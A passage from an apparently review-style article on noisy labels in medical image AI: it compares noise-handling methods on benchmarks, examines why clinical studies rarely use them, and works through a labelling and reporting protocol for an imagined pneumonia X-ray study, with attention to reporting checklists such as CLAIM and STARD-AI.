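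The distribution of errors across hospitals mattered more than the choice among the better methods. When about half of each hospital's outlines were noisy, FedAvg's average score fell by 1.0 point, from 70.6 to 69.6. When some hospitals had only noisy outlines and the others only clean ones, it fell by 3.0 points, though the average share of noisy outlines was similar. Bujotzek and colleagues caution that this share varied from 29% to 74% between collections. Even so, a group of hospitals can act on the finding by spreading its expert annotators across all sites.

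### Simulated outline errors look easier

Methods for handling errors in outlines do better on artificial errors. Fu and colleagues corrupted half of the training outlines in three public datasets by shrinking them, expanding them, or replacing them with another model's outlines. They then compared their own method and seven existing ones with ordinary training of the same network.

| Collection and type of error | Clean labels, ordinary training | Noisy labels, ordinary training | Best existing method | Fu and colleagues' method |
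|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart chamber, another model's outlines | 91.6 | 83.4 | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| Heart chamber, shrunk or expanded | 91.6 | 89.0 | 90.5 | 90.6 |
| Pancreas, another model's outlines | 79.2 | 74.3 | 77.9 | 78.6 |
| Pancreas, shrunk or expanded | 79.2 | 78.4 | 80.5 | 81.5 |
| Brain tumours, another model's outlines | 91.9 | 86.2 | 88.9 | 90.1 |
| Brain tumours, shrunk or expanded | 91.9 | 87.9 | 90.9 | 91.0 |

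All seven existing methods beat ordinary training on the Dice score in all six tests, which never happened with real errors. This is likely because half of the scans kept perfect outlines, which gave the methods reliable examples to learn from. Shrinking and expanding the outlines did little harm even with ordinary training (a loss of 0.8 points on the pancreas), since errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Using the other model's outlines lowered the score by 4.9 points on the pancreas and 8.2 on the heart, probably because that model repeats its mistakes.

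The new method scores 0.1 to 1.6 points higher than the best existing one. On the pancreas, it also beats ordinary training on clean labels by 2.3 points, so part of the gain must come from something other than handling noise, as with FedSelect. Training all the methods on clean labels would have shown how large that part is. The heart and pancreas tests used only 20 scans each.

### Choosing a method

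The most useful step may be to recover the correct label from the source rather than use a noise-handling method. Ullah and colleagues, for example, recovered the diagnosis for each eye from the clinicians' keywords instead of using a robust loss. Methods that guess the correct label make sense when the source no longer contains it.

Many published gains from noisy-label methods shrink or vanish against a strong baseline, such as ordinary training of a pretrained network with early stopping, so a team may need to include that baseline in its comparison. The evidence supports different choices for different datasets.

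| Situation | What to try | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered errors, about 20% or fewer | Symmetric cross-entropy or label smoothing | Symmetric cross-entropy gained 1.5 to 2.9 points on all four LNMBench datasets with 20% artificial noise |
| Scattered errors near 50%, no very rare classes | Co-teaching if the noise rate is known, otherwise DivideMix | Gains of 12 to 15 points on colon tissue, blood cells and organs |
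| Confusion between similar diagnoses, with rare classes | Label smoothing at 10% to 20% noise, the agreement filter above that, and not Co-teaching | Li and Wang's skin images |
| Unequal classes and human grading errors | Modified DISC, compared with ordinary training | Best or close to best on DRTiD and Kaggle DR+ |
| Consistent errors from report-reading software | Correct the labels first, since no method is reliable here | Small and uncertain gains on CheXpert |
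| Outlines from several hospitals | FedAvg, then IOP-FL or FedSelect | Average gains of about 1 point |

These are starting points, because each row is based on only a handful of datasets. For example, symmetric cross-entropy did better than ordinary training on every artificial dataset with the validation score, but 4.3 points worse on DRTiD.

Neither benchmark includes a method that learns from a clean subset, so no head-to-head result shows how much such methods gain. A clean subset is still valuable as a referee between methods, provided it is big enough. Suppose that on a share $d$ of the cases one model is right and the other wrong. With $n$ clean cases, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about

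$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

If $d$ is 15%, 400 clean cases give a 95% interval of about ±3.8 points, which is wider than most of the gains at 20% noise. Narrowing it to ±3 points takes about 640 cases. Rare classes need their own case count, since five dermatofibromas in a clean subset are too few to show that a method misses them all.

Small datasets call for methods that keep every image. The agreement filter discarded almost half of the correctly labelled skin images when 40% of labels were wrong at random. At those rates, a team with 1,600 images would keep about 510 of its 960 correctly labelled images, spread over all its classes. The four methods that only select images trailed ordinary training by 14 to 22 points on DRTiD, which has 1,600 training images, and by 4 to 16 points on Kaggle DR+. Other differences between the two datasets could explain part of that gap, but a robust loss or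 label smoothing avoids the risk of discarding correctly labelled images. If two methods score within the interval of each other, the team should use the one with fewer settings to tune.

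## Why most clinical studies do not use these methods

Researchers who study noisy labels have complained for years that other medical researchers ignore their methods. They are probably right, although the reviews behind the complaint did not count how many ordinary clinical studies use a noise-handling method. Several other surveys counted something similar, and interviews with development teams suggest some reasons why the methods go unused.

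### Two reviews that reported low uptake

In a review first released in 2019 and published in a journal in 2020, Karimi and colleagues surveyed the methods that general machine-learning researchers had developed for label noise and the medical imaging studies that dealt with it. They concluded that the recent progress had gone "largely unnoticed" in medical image analysis. They based this conclusion on papers about label noise and did not sample ordinary imaging studies. They thought medical teams had more reason than most to care about the problem, because their datasets are small, their experts disagree and their models' mistakes can affect patients.

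Wei and colleagues did a similar review in 2024 for classification and prediction tasks, excluding segmentation. They searched PubMed, IEEE Xplore, Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar for papers from 2016 to 2023 that combined terms such as "medical" with "noisy label", "uncertainty" or "noise". They report finding 172 articles and keeping 60. About three quarters of the 60 date from 2021 or later, so interest had grown since the earlier review. Wei and colleagues called the medical work up to date because it covered most of the techniques known in general deep learning. But they found the methods mainly in papers about label noise, and judged that adoption in mainstream medical research "remains limited".

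Their list of the 60 papers shows how each one tested its method and whether the method needs clean data. Adding up the entries gives this breakdown:

| How the paper tested its method | Method needs clean data | Method does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On cases with verified labels | 13 | 19 | 32 |
| By adding errors to the training labels | 2 | 16 | 18 |
| Both ways | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| On the same noisy data, or not stated | 0 | 8 | 8 |
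| Total | 15 | 45 | 60 |

Of the 60 papers, 34 had verified test labels, which are the better evidence. Another 18 relied entirely on label errors that the researchers had added, and Wei and colleagues note that such experiments rarely made the errors depend on the individual case, as clinical errors do. Only a quarter of the methods need clean data to work, but the rest are harder to adopt than this suggests. A method that trains without clean labels may still need some for choosing its settings, as DivideMix does.

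The review cannot support its claim about the mainstream, because its search terms selected papers about noise. A clinical team that routinely used label smoothing would not mention noisy labels in its abstract, so the search would miss it. To measure uptake, Wei and colleagues would have needed a sample of ordinary clinical studies, including those that never mention the problem. They presumably also narrowed their results before counting 172 articles, since "uncertainty" and "medical" together match far more papers than that on Google Scholar alone.

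### What surveys of ordinary studies counted

*Systematic review of research design and reporting of imaging studies* (O'Shea, Sharkey and colleagues, 2021) provides a better sample. It covers 186 studies, published between January 2016 and August 2020, that used convolutional neural networks (the standard type of network for images) to diagnose cancer from radiological images. Wei and colleagues list only about 15 papers on label noise from 2016 to 2020 for the whole of medicine. The two searches differ too much for an exact comparison, but papers about label noise were clearly a small minority.

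O'Shea and colleagues checked 186 studies against CLAIM, a checklist for reports on AI in medical imaging. Only 34 studies (18%) reported a statistic for how much readers disagreed with each other or with themselves. Fifty (27%) explained how they had combined several readers' labels. Thirty did both, and 132 did neither. A quarter defined their reference standard, and 3% explained why they had chosen it.

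These figures overstate the problem somewhat. Half of the studies took their labels from a stronger test, such as histopathology or follow-up, and a team with a biopsy for every patient has less need to report how well its radiologists agree. The survey also recorded whether a paper named its loss function but not which one, so it cannot show how many teams used a robust loss.

Three other reviews counted how many studies in their fields reported reader agreement. *A systematic review of natural language processing applied to radiology reports* covers software that reads reports, *A systematic review of artificial intelligence in radiotherapy associated cardiovascular toxicity* covers heart damage after radiotherapy, and *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* covers inflammation around the tips of tooth roots.

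| Field | Year of review | Studies that reported agreement | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer diagnosis from images | 2021 | 34 of 186 | 18% |
| Software that reads radiology reports | 2021 | 56 of about 165 | 34% |
| Heart damage after radiotherapy | 2026 | 6 of 34 | 18% |
| Inflammation at tooth roots | 2026 | 17 of 44 | 39% |

Of the other 27 studies in the dental review, 17 gave no information about agreement, seven mentioned that readers had reached a consensus but gave no coefficient, and three gave a coefficient for something other than their own labels. Where studies reported agreement, kappa was as low as 0.27.

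Authors are much more willing to describe who did the labelling. *Pre-analytical reporting in AI-assisted cervical cytology*, a review of software for reading cervical smears, found the annotators' qualifications reported for 27 of 28 datasets and the number of annotators for 21. In *Deep learning in rib fracture imaging*, reviewers judged that about 75% of 25 studies had described their annotation properly and completely. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Deep Learning Models on Knee MRIs* found that 8 of 12 studies clearly explained how they established the true diagnosis. Far fewer studies gave reasons for their choices. According to *The accuracy and quality of image-based artificial intelligence for muscle-invasive bladder cancer*, only about 6% met the checklist item on choosing between alternative reference standards. A typical paper therefore states that two experienced radiologists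 labelled the images, but gives readers no way to estimate how many labels are wrong.

None of these surveys specifically counted noise-handling methods. *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) came closer. It reviewed 274 papers on how well medical models withstand imperfect data and changed conditions. Label noise, one of the eight concepts it identified, came up in 23% of the applications that used images. Every paper in the sample was about robustness, so the share among ordinary studies is presumably much lower.

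*AI-Driven Real-Time Monitoring of Cardiovascular Conditions With Wearable Devices* (Abedi, Verma and colleagues, 2025) applied the same eight concepts to 19 studies that were not selected for a focus on robustness. Most used wearable sensors to detect irregular heart rhythms. The review describes no study that examined label noise. Some teams had cardiologists annotate the recordings but did not report how well the cardiologists agreed or test whether their disagreements affected the model. This is the most direct evidence of low uptake, but it comes from a small sample in one field.

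### Errors that stay out of sight

A team looks for a remedy only after it has noticed a problem, and label errors are easy to overlook. A test set labelled in the same way as the training set hides them. Five of the 19 wearable studies used special techniques for class imbalance, such as giving rare heart rhythms more weight in the loss. Those techniques alter training as much as a robust loss does, so these teams seem to have had no general objection to changing how they trained their models. But anyone can find class imbalance by counting the cases in each class, whereas finding label errors requires somebody to read the cases again.

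Label errors are even harder to find in public datasets, because a team that downloads one usually cannot consult the patients' records or ask the original readers what they meant. Of the 174 cancer imaging studies that named their data source, 79 used only public data and 10 combined public data with their own. Researchers in seven of the wearable studies trained models on public data, such as the heart recordings in the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, and then tested them on their own participants. Abedi and colleagues criticise these teams for not examining the label noise that the mismatch between training and test data might cause. Part of that mismatch is a change of setting rather than label noise, since a correct hospital label stays correct when someone uses the model at home. The review also excluded studies that used only existing datasets, so the field probably depends on inherited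 labels more than the 19 studies do.

Lack of awareness is only part of the explanation. For *This ground truth is muddy anyway* (2025), Högberg interviewed 15 researchers and doctoral students who develop medical AI in Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands. Many of them knew that their labels were flawed. One, who predicted disease from patient records, said that doctors use perhaps a hundred of the thousands of diagnosis codes, and that some recorded diagnoses are inaccurate. Another, who trained networks to find anomalies on ultrasound, said that an anomaly missing from the register may have gone undocumented. He assumed the register was right anyway, because he needed some reference to train and test against. In other interviews, the labels did not come up as a problem, and people treated them as facts. Högberg recruited partly through personal contacts, so the interviews show which attitudes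 exist but not how common each one is.

Developers may also have little influence over the labels they receive. *Ground Truth Or Dare* (2023), based on work in three health-tech organisations, describes how regulation, commercial pressures and the setting a dataset comes from affect the choice of categories before anyone labels a case.

### The noise rate, clean validation data and code

Some methods need information that most teams lack. Ma and colleagues point out that sample selection usually depends on knowing the noise rate in advance, which limits its use in practice. This explains why a team might avoid Co-teaching, but the limitation does not apply to robust losses or DivideMix. A team could also estimate the noise rate by re-reading a few hundred randomly chosen cases. According to the surveys, most teams do not report how often two readers of the same case agree, which suggests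 that few have done even part of that work.

The need for clean validation data is a more serious obstacle. Bujotzek and colleagues note that many methods for noisy outlines rely on a clean validation set, and that hospitals training a model together without pooling their scans do not have one. They therefore looked for methods for their benchmark that do not need one.

Small datasets make it hard to tell whether a method has helped. The dental datasets had a median of 312 images, and the cancer imaging studies had a median of 367 participants. Suppose a team with 312 images sets aside a fifth, about 62, for testing. If ordinary training and a noise-handling method give different results on 15% of cases, with one right and the other wrong, the 95% interval around the difference in accuracy is about ±10 points, even if every test label is right. Symmetric cross-entropy gained less than 3 points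 on the benchmark datasets with 20% artificial noise. The team could try the method, see no clear change and reasonably drop it. This explanation fits small clinical studies well, but not the large public X-ray collections.

Missing code is a less important reason. Developers built most of the methods designed for medical images for one dataset and did not release them, so a clinical team would have to rebuild them from the papers. General-purpose methods are easier to obtain. Ma and colleagues released code for ten of them in December 2025, and Bujotzek and colleagues released code for methods that handle outlines in June 2026. The simplest methods hardly need a release, since label smoothing is one setting and a robust loss takes a few lines of code. Computing demands are an obstacle for some of the others. Bujotzek and colleagues had to cut the batch size to one sample to run FedSelect,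 the method that ranked first.

### Better labels instead of altered training

Teams that worry about their labels tend to look for better ones. One of Högberg's interviewees recruited neurologists to colour in every region of the brain on each slice of a scan, which could take a whole day per brain. He complained about the expense but thought it was worth it. Another, who worked on breast cancer risk, tried to take data from university hospitals because he had seen studies in which one hospital was in extreme cases four times as accurate as another. His team also preferred to judge its model against the patient's outcome five years later rather than the radiologist's reading on the day of screening.

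*Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) found similar habits in interviews about annotation outside medicine. Eight participants judged quality by checking whether a subset of the labels looked right, seven calculated agreement between annotators, and four compared the labels with a trusted set. If the labels were not good enough, teams either collected new ones or removed the worst. Seven participants said limits such as cost and time kept them from using experts regularly.

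Gondara, Arbour and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging AI Innovation and Healthcare Needs*, describe four years of building language models and putting them into daily use to read pathology reports for British Columbia's cancer registry. They recommend writing a codebook with examples of common and borderline cases, having several people label a small pilot set, and revising the codebook where the labels differ. They want high agreement between annotators if data are scarce and mistakes are serious. They think one annotator may be enough when data are plentiful, because models are "known to be robust in presence of noisy labels". They then suggest re-reading the cases that the trained model gets wrong.

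Gondara and colleagues clearly considered label noise, but their plan uses no special training method. This suits their task, because an annotator who is unsure of a label can usually settle it by rereading the report. The plan works less well for consistent errors, because the model learns them and nobody rereads those cases.

There are good reasons to prefer better labels. Correcting test labels makes the published score more accurate, whereas a robust loss leaves those labels unchanged. Corrected training labels also remain useful when the team changes its network. But expert time is expensive, and Rafferty and Rajan call manual relabelling impractical on the scale of the public X-ray collections. Methods that need no re-reading would be most useful for those collections, if they worked reliably on the errors made by report-reading software. The evidence for this explanation is also indirect,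 because the interviews covered how people obtain and check labels, not why they don't use noise-handling methods.

### What journals and regulators ask for

The CLAIM checklist includes items on the variability between annotators and on how their labels were combined. Most of the studies that O'Shea and colleagues reviewed came out before researchers had such a checklist, which could explain their low scores. It cannot explain why so few of the 34 imaging studies in the 2026 review of heart damage after radiotherapy reported reader variability. Those studies met 71% of the checklist on average, compared with a median of 40% for the older cancer studies, but only 18% of each group reported reader variability. The match may be a coincidence, since the fields differ and 34 studies is a small number. Still, the newer studies did well on items that an author can complete at the writing stage,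 such as the study's aims and data sources. Authors can report reader variability only if several people read the same cases, which the team has to arrange before the study is finished.

*Reproducible Reporting of the Collection and Evaluation of Annotations* presents a voluntary checklist for describing how a team collected its labels, and tries it out on a pathology project led by scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration.

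Neither CLAIM, as O'Shea and colleagues applied it, nor the surveys built on it include an item on whether a team did anything about wrong labels during training. The closest item concerns robustness to changes such as sample size, noise and imaging equipment. A team can therefore satisfy a reviewer using the checklist without considering a noise-handling method. The missing item explains why studies don't use these methods better than it explains a failure to measure agreement.

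### Neglect or reasonable caution?

Wei and colleagues see the low uptake as neglect. They argue that reweighting, robust losses and curriculum learning take little effort and fit into existing work, and they want researchers to treat label noise as a standard part of any medical study. They cite evidence that label noise does harm, including work by Samala and colleagues in which 10% wrong labels greatly increased a network's error on new cases. Other researchers had found that networks tolerate wrong labels, but Wei and colleagues reply that those experiments did not test whether a noise-handling method would have improved the same networks further.

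That is a fair argument for trying the methods that take little effort, but it gives little indication of how often they help. The same review acknowledges that few studies had compared the methods with each other, and calls for a benchmark. Even among its 60 papers, only about a third used a robust loss, reweighting or curriculum learning.

Later benchmarks also support caution. Ma and colleagues tested published methods on real clinical errors and found that they usually failed to beat ordinary training. For outlines, the gains over plain averaging were small, and Bujotzek and colleagues warn against assuming that the specialised methods are better. They note that real hospital networks still use training based on plain averaging, and link this to the fact that most of the evidence for the alternatives comes from artificial errors. A clinical team that has read both papers could reasonably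 stay with a pretrained network and early stopping.

The benchmarks do not show whether all the techniques that Wei and colleagues recommend work. Ma and colleagues tested one robust loss, with mixed results on real label errors, but did not test any standard form of the other two techniques, reweighting and curriculum learning.

The benchmarks are too recent to have influenced the teams in O'Shea and colleagues' survey, whose studies came out by August 2020. Some of those teams may have tried a method and dropped it after seeing no gain, but researchers seldom publish such attempts. Caution therefore seems justified in hindsight, but it is less likely to explain their choice than the lack of visible errors, small test sets and the use of biopsies as labels.

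Caution is a much weaker reason for not measuring agreement between readers than for not using robust training methods. A team may not need a robust loss if its labels come from biopsies, or if its label errors are scattered and it has many cases. But a team that does not know how reliable its labels are cannot tell whether either condition applies. The surveys document the failure to measure agreement far better than the neglect of robust training methods, and measuring it only requires a second person to read some of the cases.

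Reviewers could count noise-handling methods directly without much difficulty. Those who already check whether a paper names its loss function could record which loss it was, whether the team used label smoothing, and how it chose the final model. In a sample like the 186 cancer studies, this would also identify teams that use noise-tolerant training out of habit, which a search for "noisy label" would miss.

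## How to plan and report a study with imperfect labels

Measuring label error takes readers' time, which is hard to find later if the team does not reserve it before the study starts. Wei and colleagues call for every medical study to routinely address label noise, and they stress a clean evaluation set but leave the other details open. A workable protocol starts by defining what the label means, then makes each later decision after the ones it depends on.

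Suppose a hospital team has 20,000 chest X-rays, one per patient, and wants software that flags pneumonia. A report labeller marked 2,500 of the X-rays as pneumonia and 17,500 as no pneumonia. The team has three radiologists for 200 hours in total. As in the earlier invented audit, 36% of the "pneumonia" labels and 2.3% of the "no pneumonia" labels are wrong, but the team does not know this yet.

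### Defining the label and preparing the readers

The label "pneumonia" could mean an infection the patient had, a white patch that looks like infection, or a diagnosis the reporting radiologist mentioned. The study team chooses one meaning and writes it down, for example "an opacity on this film that the reader thinks is probably infection", with the answers yes, no and uncertain. It also records what the existing labels mean. Rafferty and Rajan ask dataset makers to document the labelling tool, its version, its rules and how it treats uncertain findings, and a team that runs its own labeller can do the same.

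The written instructions should include example films for each answer, especially borderline ones. The team can record who labelled what and how using the checklist *Reproducible Reporting of the Collection and Evaluation of Annotations*. FDA scientists tried it out on a pathology project, but it applies to any medical images that people interpret. The radiologists should come from more than one hospital if possible. The team assigns films to them at random and hides the reports, the existing labels and the model's predictions from them.

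The team then tests the instructions in a pilot. All three radiologists read the same 60 films, half of them recorded as pneumonia, and discuss every disagreement. If they disagree mostly about how faint an opacity can be and still count, the team adds a rule and examples and repeats the pilot on new films. The pilot also shows how long a reading takes. The budget below is based on two minutes per reading, and at three minutes the same plan would need about 290 hours.

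### Dividing 200 hours

| Step | Films | Readers per film | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, including four hours of discussion | 60 | 3 | 10 |
| Test set | 900 | 3 | 90 |
| Discussion of disputed test films | 180 | 3 | 18 |
| Second reading of some test films, weeks later | 50 | 3 | 5 |
| Audit of the training labels | 600 | 2, and a third for disputes | 43 |
| Relabelling of training films | 1,020 | 1 | 34 |

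The test set takes more than half of the time because its errors distort the published score. A random sample of 900 films would contain only about 90 pneumonias. If the model's sensitivity is 85%, its 95% interval would extend about 7 percentage points either way. The team therefore draws 300 films recorded as pneumonia and 600 recorded as no pneumonia, which together contain about 206 pneumonias. It weights each film by the number of films it represents in the collection, which is 8.3 for the first group and 29 for the second.

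The interval narrows only to about 5.5 points because about 14 of the 206 pneumonias come from films recorded as negative, and those 14 represent a fifth of all the pneumonias in the collection. The team must keep them in the calculation, since a test set of recorded positives alone would leave out the cases that the reports missed.

The team audits 600 other films, 200 recorded as pneumonia and 400 as no pneumonia, to estimate the noise rate and the transition matrix. It then uses the same films as a clean validation set, so it can choose settings without touching the test labels. After the final analysis, the team can pool the audit and test films to estimate the error rates more precisely. The audit alone puts the share of missed pneumonias between 12% and 32%, and pooling would narrow this to roughly 14% to 27%.

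That leaves 18,500 films for training, of which about 1,100 have a wrong label, and 34 hours to correct some of them.

Several findings would change this division:

- If many patients had a CT scan or reliable follow-up, the team could use it for part of the test set and spend the saved hours on relabelling. It would still need readers for patients without a scan, because doctors choose whom to scan.
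- If the radiologists agree poorly in the pilot, the team should move hours from relabelling to the definition and the discussions. Single readings of training films are worth little when another reader would often reverse them.
- If the audit finds 1% of the labels wrong, relabelling can wait, and a larger test set is the better use of the time.
- If the errors come from one recurring phrase in the reports, the team can correct the labeller and run it again, which takes a few hours of checking and repairs every affected film.
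- If the disease is rarer, the test set needs more of the recorded positives, and may need nearly all of them.

### Relabel, or collect more data?

The team could also use the 34 hours to read new films. *Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) found that when labels are noisy, labelling the same cases again can beat labelling new ones, especially if new cases cost something to obtain. Repeating labels for carefully chosen cases generally worked better than repeating them for all. *Learning From Noisy Singly-Labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2018) proved that, with a fixed budget and unlimited unlabelled data, one label each for many cases is better than several each for a few, as long as the annotators are accurate enough. Neither paper tested medical images, but a rough calculation shows why both can be right.

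Suppose a task has two equally common classes and a share $\epsilon$ of the labels is wrong at random. As the $1-2\epsilon$ rule implies, $n$ such cases teach a model about as much as $n(1-2\epsilon)^2$ correctly labelled ones. Correcting one wrong label adds $4(1-2\epsilon)$ to this number, and reading one new case correctly adds $(1-2\epsilon)(1+2\epsilon)$. If a share $h$ of the re-read labels turns out to be wrong, re-reading beats new cases when

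$$h > \frac{1+2\epsilon}{4}$$

When 6% of labels are wrong, re-reading existing cases is better than labeling new ones only if more than 28% of the re-read labels are wrong. A random sample falls well short of that, but a good search for suspect labels can exceed it. The threshold is lower for a rare disease. A label's value is then the squared correlation between recorded and true labels, which simplifies to $(1-2\epsilon)^2$ when the classes are balanced. In the imagined study, re-reading films recorded as pneumonia is worthwhile once about 19% of those labels are wrong, and 36% of them are.

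The same calculation compares four uses of the 34 hours. The last column shows how many correctly labelled films would be as useful for training as each change.

| What one radiologist reads (1,020 films) | Wrong labels corrected | Worth in correctly labelled films |
|---|---|---|
| Training films chosen at random | about 60 | about 400 |
| New films without labels | 0 | about 900 |
| Training films recorded as pneumonia | about 370 | about 2,300 |
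| Films flagged by a search that is right half the time | about 510 | about 4,000 |

The team needs no model for the third option, because it already knows from the audit where the errors are. It can read the first 100 films that a search flags and switch to the recorded positives if 36 or fewer of those films turn out to be mislabeled.

The calculation assumes that the radiologist is always right and that errors are random within each class. It also leaves out the option of adding films with report-derived labels, which requires no further reading. About 5,000 more of these films would improve the model roughly as much as relabelling 1,020 recorded positives. If the hospital has them, the team should add them and relabel as well. But more report-derived labels do not help with consistent errors.

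Re-reading only the films labelled positive removes false positives but leaves the missed cases labelled negative, which lowers the model's predicted probabilities. The team should therefore set the final cut-off using the clean validation films, weighted to match the real class proportions.

### Fixing the baseline and the method in advance

A team that tries eight noise-handling methods and reports the best one will probably publish a gain due to chance. Before training starts, the protocol should name the baseline, at most one or two alternatives, the measure used to compare them and the number of training runs. For the imagined study, which has two classes and fairly few label errors, a reasonable plan is to compare a pretrained network with early stopping, as the baseline, against symmetric cross-entropy. The team trains each five times with different random seeds on the same corrected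 labels.

The protocol also needs a rule for close results. With 600 clean validation films, the 95% interval around the difference in accuracy is about ±3 points, and somewhat wider after weighting. The team probably can't confirm a gain as small as those in the benchmarks, so it should decide in advance to keep the baseline unless the alternative is more accurate by more than this margin.

The team finalizes the test labels before it scores any model. If a radiologist later finds a mistake in them, the team reports the score with and without the correction, because rechecking only the films where the model disagreed with the label would unfairly raise its score.

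### Simulating noise properly

Some teams also add label errors themselves to measure how much worse their model would get with more of them. Wei and colleagues prefer testing on verified labels whenever possible. For simulations, they recommend making errors depend on the individual case, testing several levels of severity, and keeping the share of positive cases constant.

Keeping the share of positive labels constant matters because flipping labels at random can change the class balance as well as add noise. If 10% of 18,500 training films show pneumonia and the team flips 10% of all labels at random, 185 pneumonia films become negative and 1,665 healthy films become positive. The share of positive labels rises from 10% to 18%, so any change in the model could come from the new class balance. Flipping equal numbers in both directions keeps the share constant.

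| Pneumonias relabelled as negative | Healthy films relabelled as positive | Noise rate |
|---|---|---|
| 185 (10%) | 185 (1.1%) | 2% |
| 370 (20%) | 370 (2.2%) | 4% |
| 740 (40%) | 740 (4.4%) | 8% |

At the highest of these noise rates, 40% of the positive labels are wrong, even though the rate is small compared with the 20% to 50% in most benchmarks. The noise rate cannot exceed 20% here without changing the share of positives, because at 20% every pneumonia case would already be labeled negative.

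To make errors depend on the case, the team needs a measure of how difficult each film is. It can use the share of readers who disagreed, or the probability of pneumonia $\hat p_i$ from a model that did not train on that film. For the $n_1$ true pneumonias, the probability of flipping film $i$ is then

$$f_i = b\,n_1\,\frac{1-\hat p_i}{\sum_j (1-\hat p_j)}$$

where $b$ is the share of pneumonias to flip and the sum runs over all pneumonias. (If a value exceeds 1, the team sets it to 1 and spreads the rest over the other films.) Suppose there are three pneumonias with predicted probabilities of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.45, and $b$ is 20%. The flipping probabilities are about 4%, 15% and 41%, so the faint film is eleven times as likely to get a wrong label as the obvious one. Healthy films follow the same formula with $\hat p_i$ in place of $1-\hat p_i$.

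The cases that are hard for a model of this kind are the ones that are hard for neural networks, and these may differ from the cases radiologists miss. The team should also simulate at least one consistent error, such as marking every faint pneumonia negative, because tests with randomly flipped labels reveal little about the effect of consistent errors.

The starting labels have to be clean, or the simulated noise rate will be wrong. After the imagined team relabels the recorded positives, its training set still has about 4% wrong labels, so its first simulated level would really be about 6%. The team could instead run the simulation on a collection with labels from CT or biopsy. In either case, it should add errors only to the training and validation labels, include a run without added errors, and repeat every level with several seeds for both the label flips and the training. The 2020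 experiment on Korean chest X-rays shows how misleading a single run per level can be.

### Sensitivity analyses and patient groups

A sensitivity analysis recomputes the main result under other reasonable choices, usually starting with the choice of reference. Suppose the panel calls 206 test films pneumonia after discussion, though the majority had first voted "no" on 30 of them. If the model finds 160 of the other 176 and 15 of the 30, its sensitivity is 85% against the panel's final decision and 91% against the majority vote, and the paper should report both.

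The imagined team would also report the score separately for unanimous and disputed films, and train one model on the original labels to measure the effect of relabelling. Uncertain labels need a separate analysis that counts those films as positive, then as negative, then leaves them out. Rafferty and Rajan advise keeping "uncertain" as a separate label in the data, which makes this analysis possible later.

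If a network does worse at another hospital, differences in labelling may be part of the reason. Rafferty and Rajan trained seven networks on each of four public X-ray collections and tested them on all four. One network trained on PadChest, a Spanish collection, had an average AUC of 0.944 on PadChest and 0.646 on CheXpert. The collections differ in patients, equipment, labelling software and what each label covers, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences. The imagined team could keep labelling differences out of its comparison by having its own three radiologists label the outside films. Labelling 300 films would take 30 hours, nearly the whole relabelling budget.

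Reporting results by patient group requires more cases. If a group makes up 10% of patients, the test set contains about 20 pneumonias from that group, and the confidence interval around a sensitivity of 85% extends about 16 points either way. Narrowing that to 7 points either way requires about 80 more pneumonias, which the team could find by reading another 125 recorded positives from the group. That would take about 15 hours, including discussions.

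Label error rates can also differ between groups, which is harder to measure. The 400 negative films in the audit contain about nine missed pneumonias, so splitting them by sex leaves four or five in each group, too few to show whether the reports miss more pneumonias in women. The team should still publish the counts for each group, because other teams can combine them.

### What reporting guidelines and regulators require

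The most detailed guideline for imaging studies is CLAIM, which Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, updated with a panel of 72 contributors. It has 44 items, and authors mark each one "yes", "no" or "not applicable". It replaces "ground truth" with "reference standard", on the grounds that a label in biomedicine may be uncertain. Five items concern the reference standard:

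- Item 14 covers the method, in enough detail for readers to repeat it, including the instructions given to annotators.
- Item 15 covers the reasons for choosing it and its potential errors, biases and limitations.
- Item 16 covers the source of the annotations, and the number, qualifications and training of the annotators.
- Item 17 covers how the team annotated the test set, and whether and how software extracted labels from reports or records.
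- Item 18 covers the methods used to measure variability between and within readers, to reduce it, "and/or" to resolve disagreements.

As item 18 is worded, authors can satisfy it by describing how they settled disagreements, without publishing a kappa. CLAIM also defines the reference standard as the benchmark for measuring a model's performance, so a team with a careful test set could complete items 14 to 18 and reveal little about how many of its software-made training labels are wrong. Items 32 and 33 come closer to covering this, since authors must explain any differences between the training and test annotations and how they dealt with those differences. A robust loss belongs under item 25, which covers the choice of loss function.

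The *TRIPOD+AI statement* is a checklist for clinical prediction models, including those built from patient records. It calls for authors to define the outcome, explain how and when they assessed it, and state whether the method was consistent across sociodemographic groups. If the assessment involves judgement, they should also describe the assessors' qualifications and demographic characteristics. The checklist also covers any blinding and performance for key subgroups. No item requires a measure of agreement or a noise rate, although a label audit would fit under item 7, on quality checking.

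Reviewers use a different tool, *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), to judge whether a prediction study is sound. It has 34 questions, 16 on developing a model and 18 on evaluating it. Reviewers consider whether the outcome was defined and assessed appropriately and similarly for all participants, whether the assessors worked without the predictor data, and whether the timing was suitable. None of the questions concerns reader agreement or the share of wrong labels.

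The question about predictor data is awkward for imaging, because a radiologist who labels a chest X-ray by looking at it uses the same data as the model. A strict reviewer would have to answer "no". Labels from CT or follow-up avoid this problem. When the label means only "visible on this film", reading the film is the right method, and the paper should include that definition.

STARD-AI (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*) extends the older STARD guideline. Under the 2015 version of STARD, authors describe the reference standard in enough detail for others to repeat it, justify the choice, and state whether the people applying it knew the result of the test under study. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines* (2026)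 criticises STARD-AI for its length and its lack of detailed instructions for authors.

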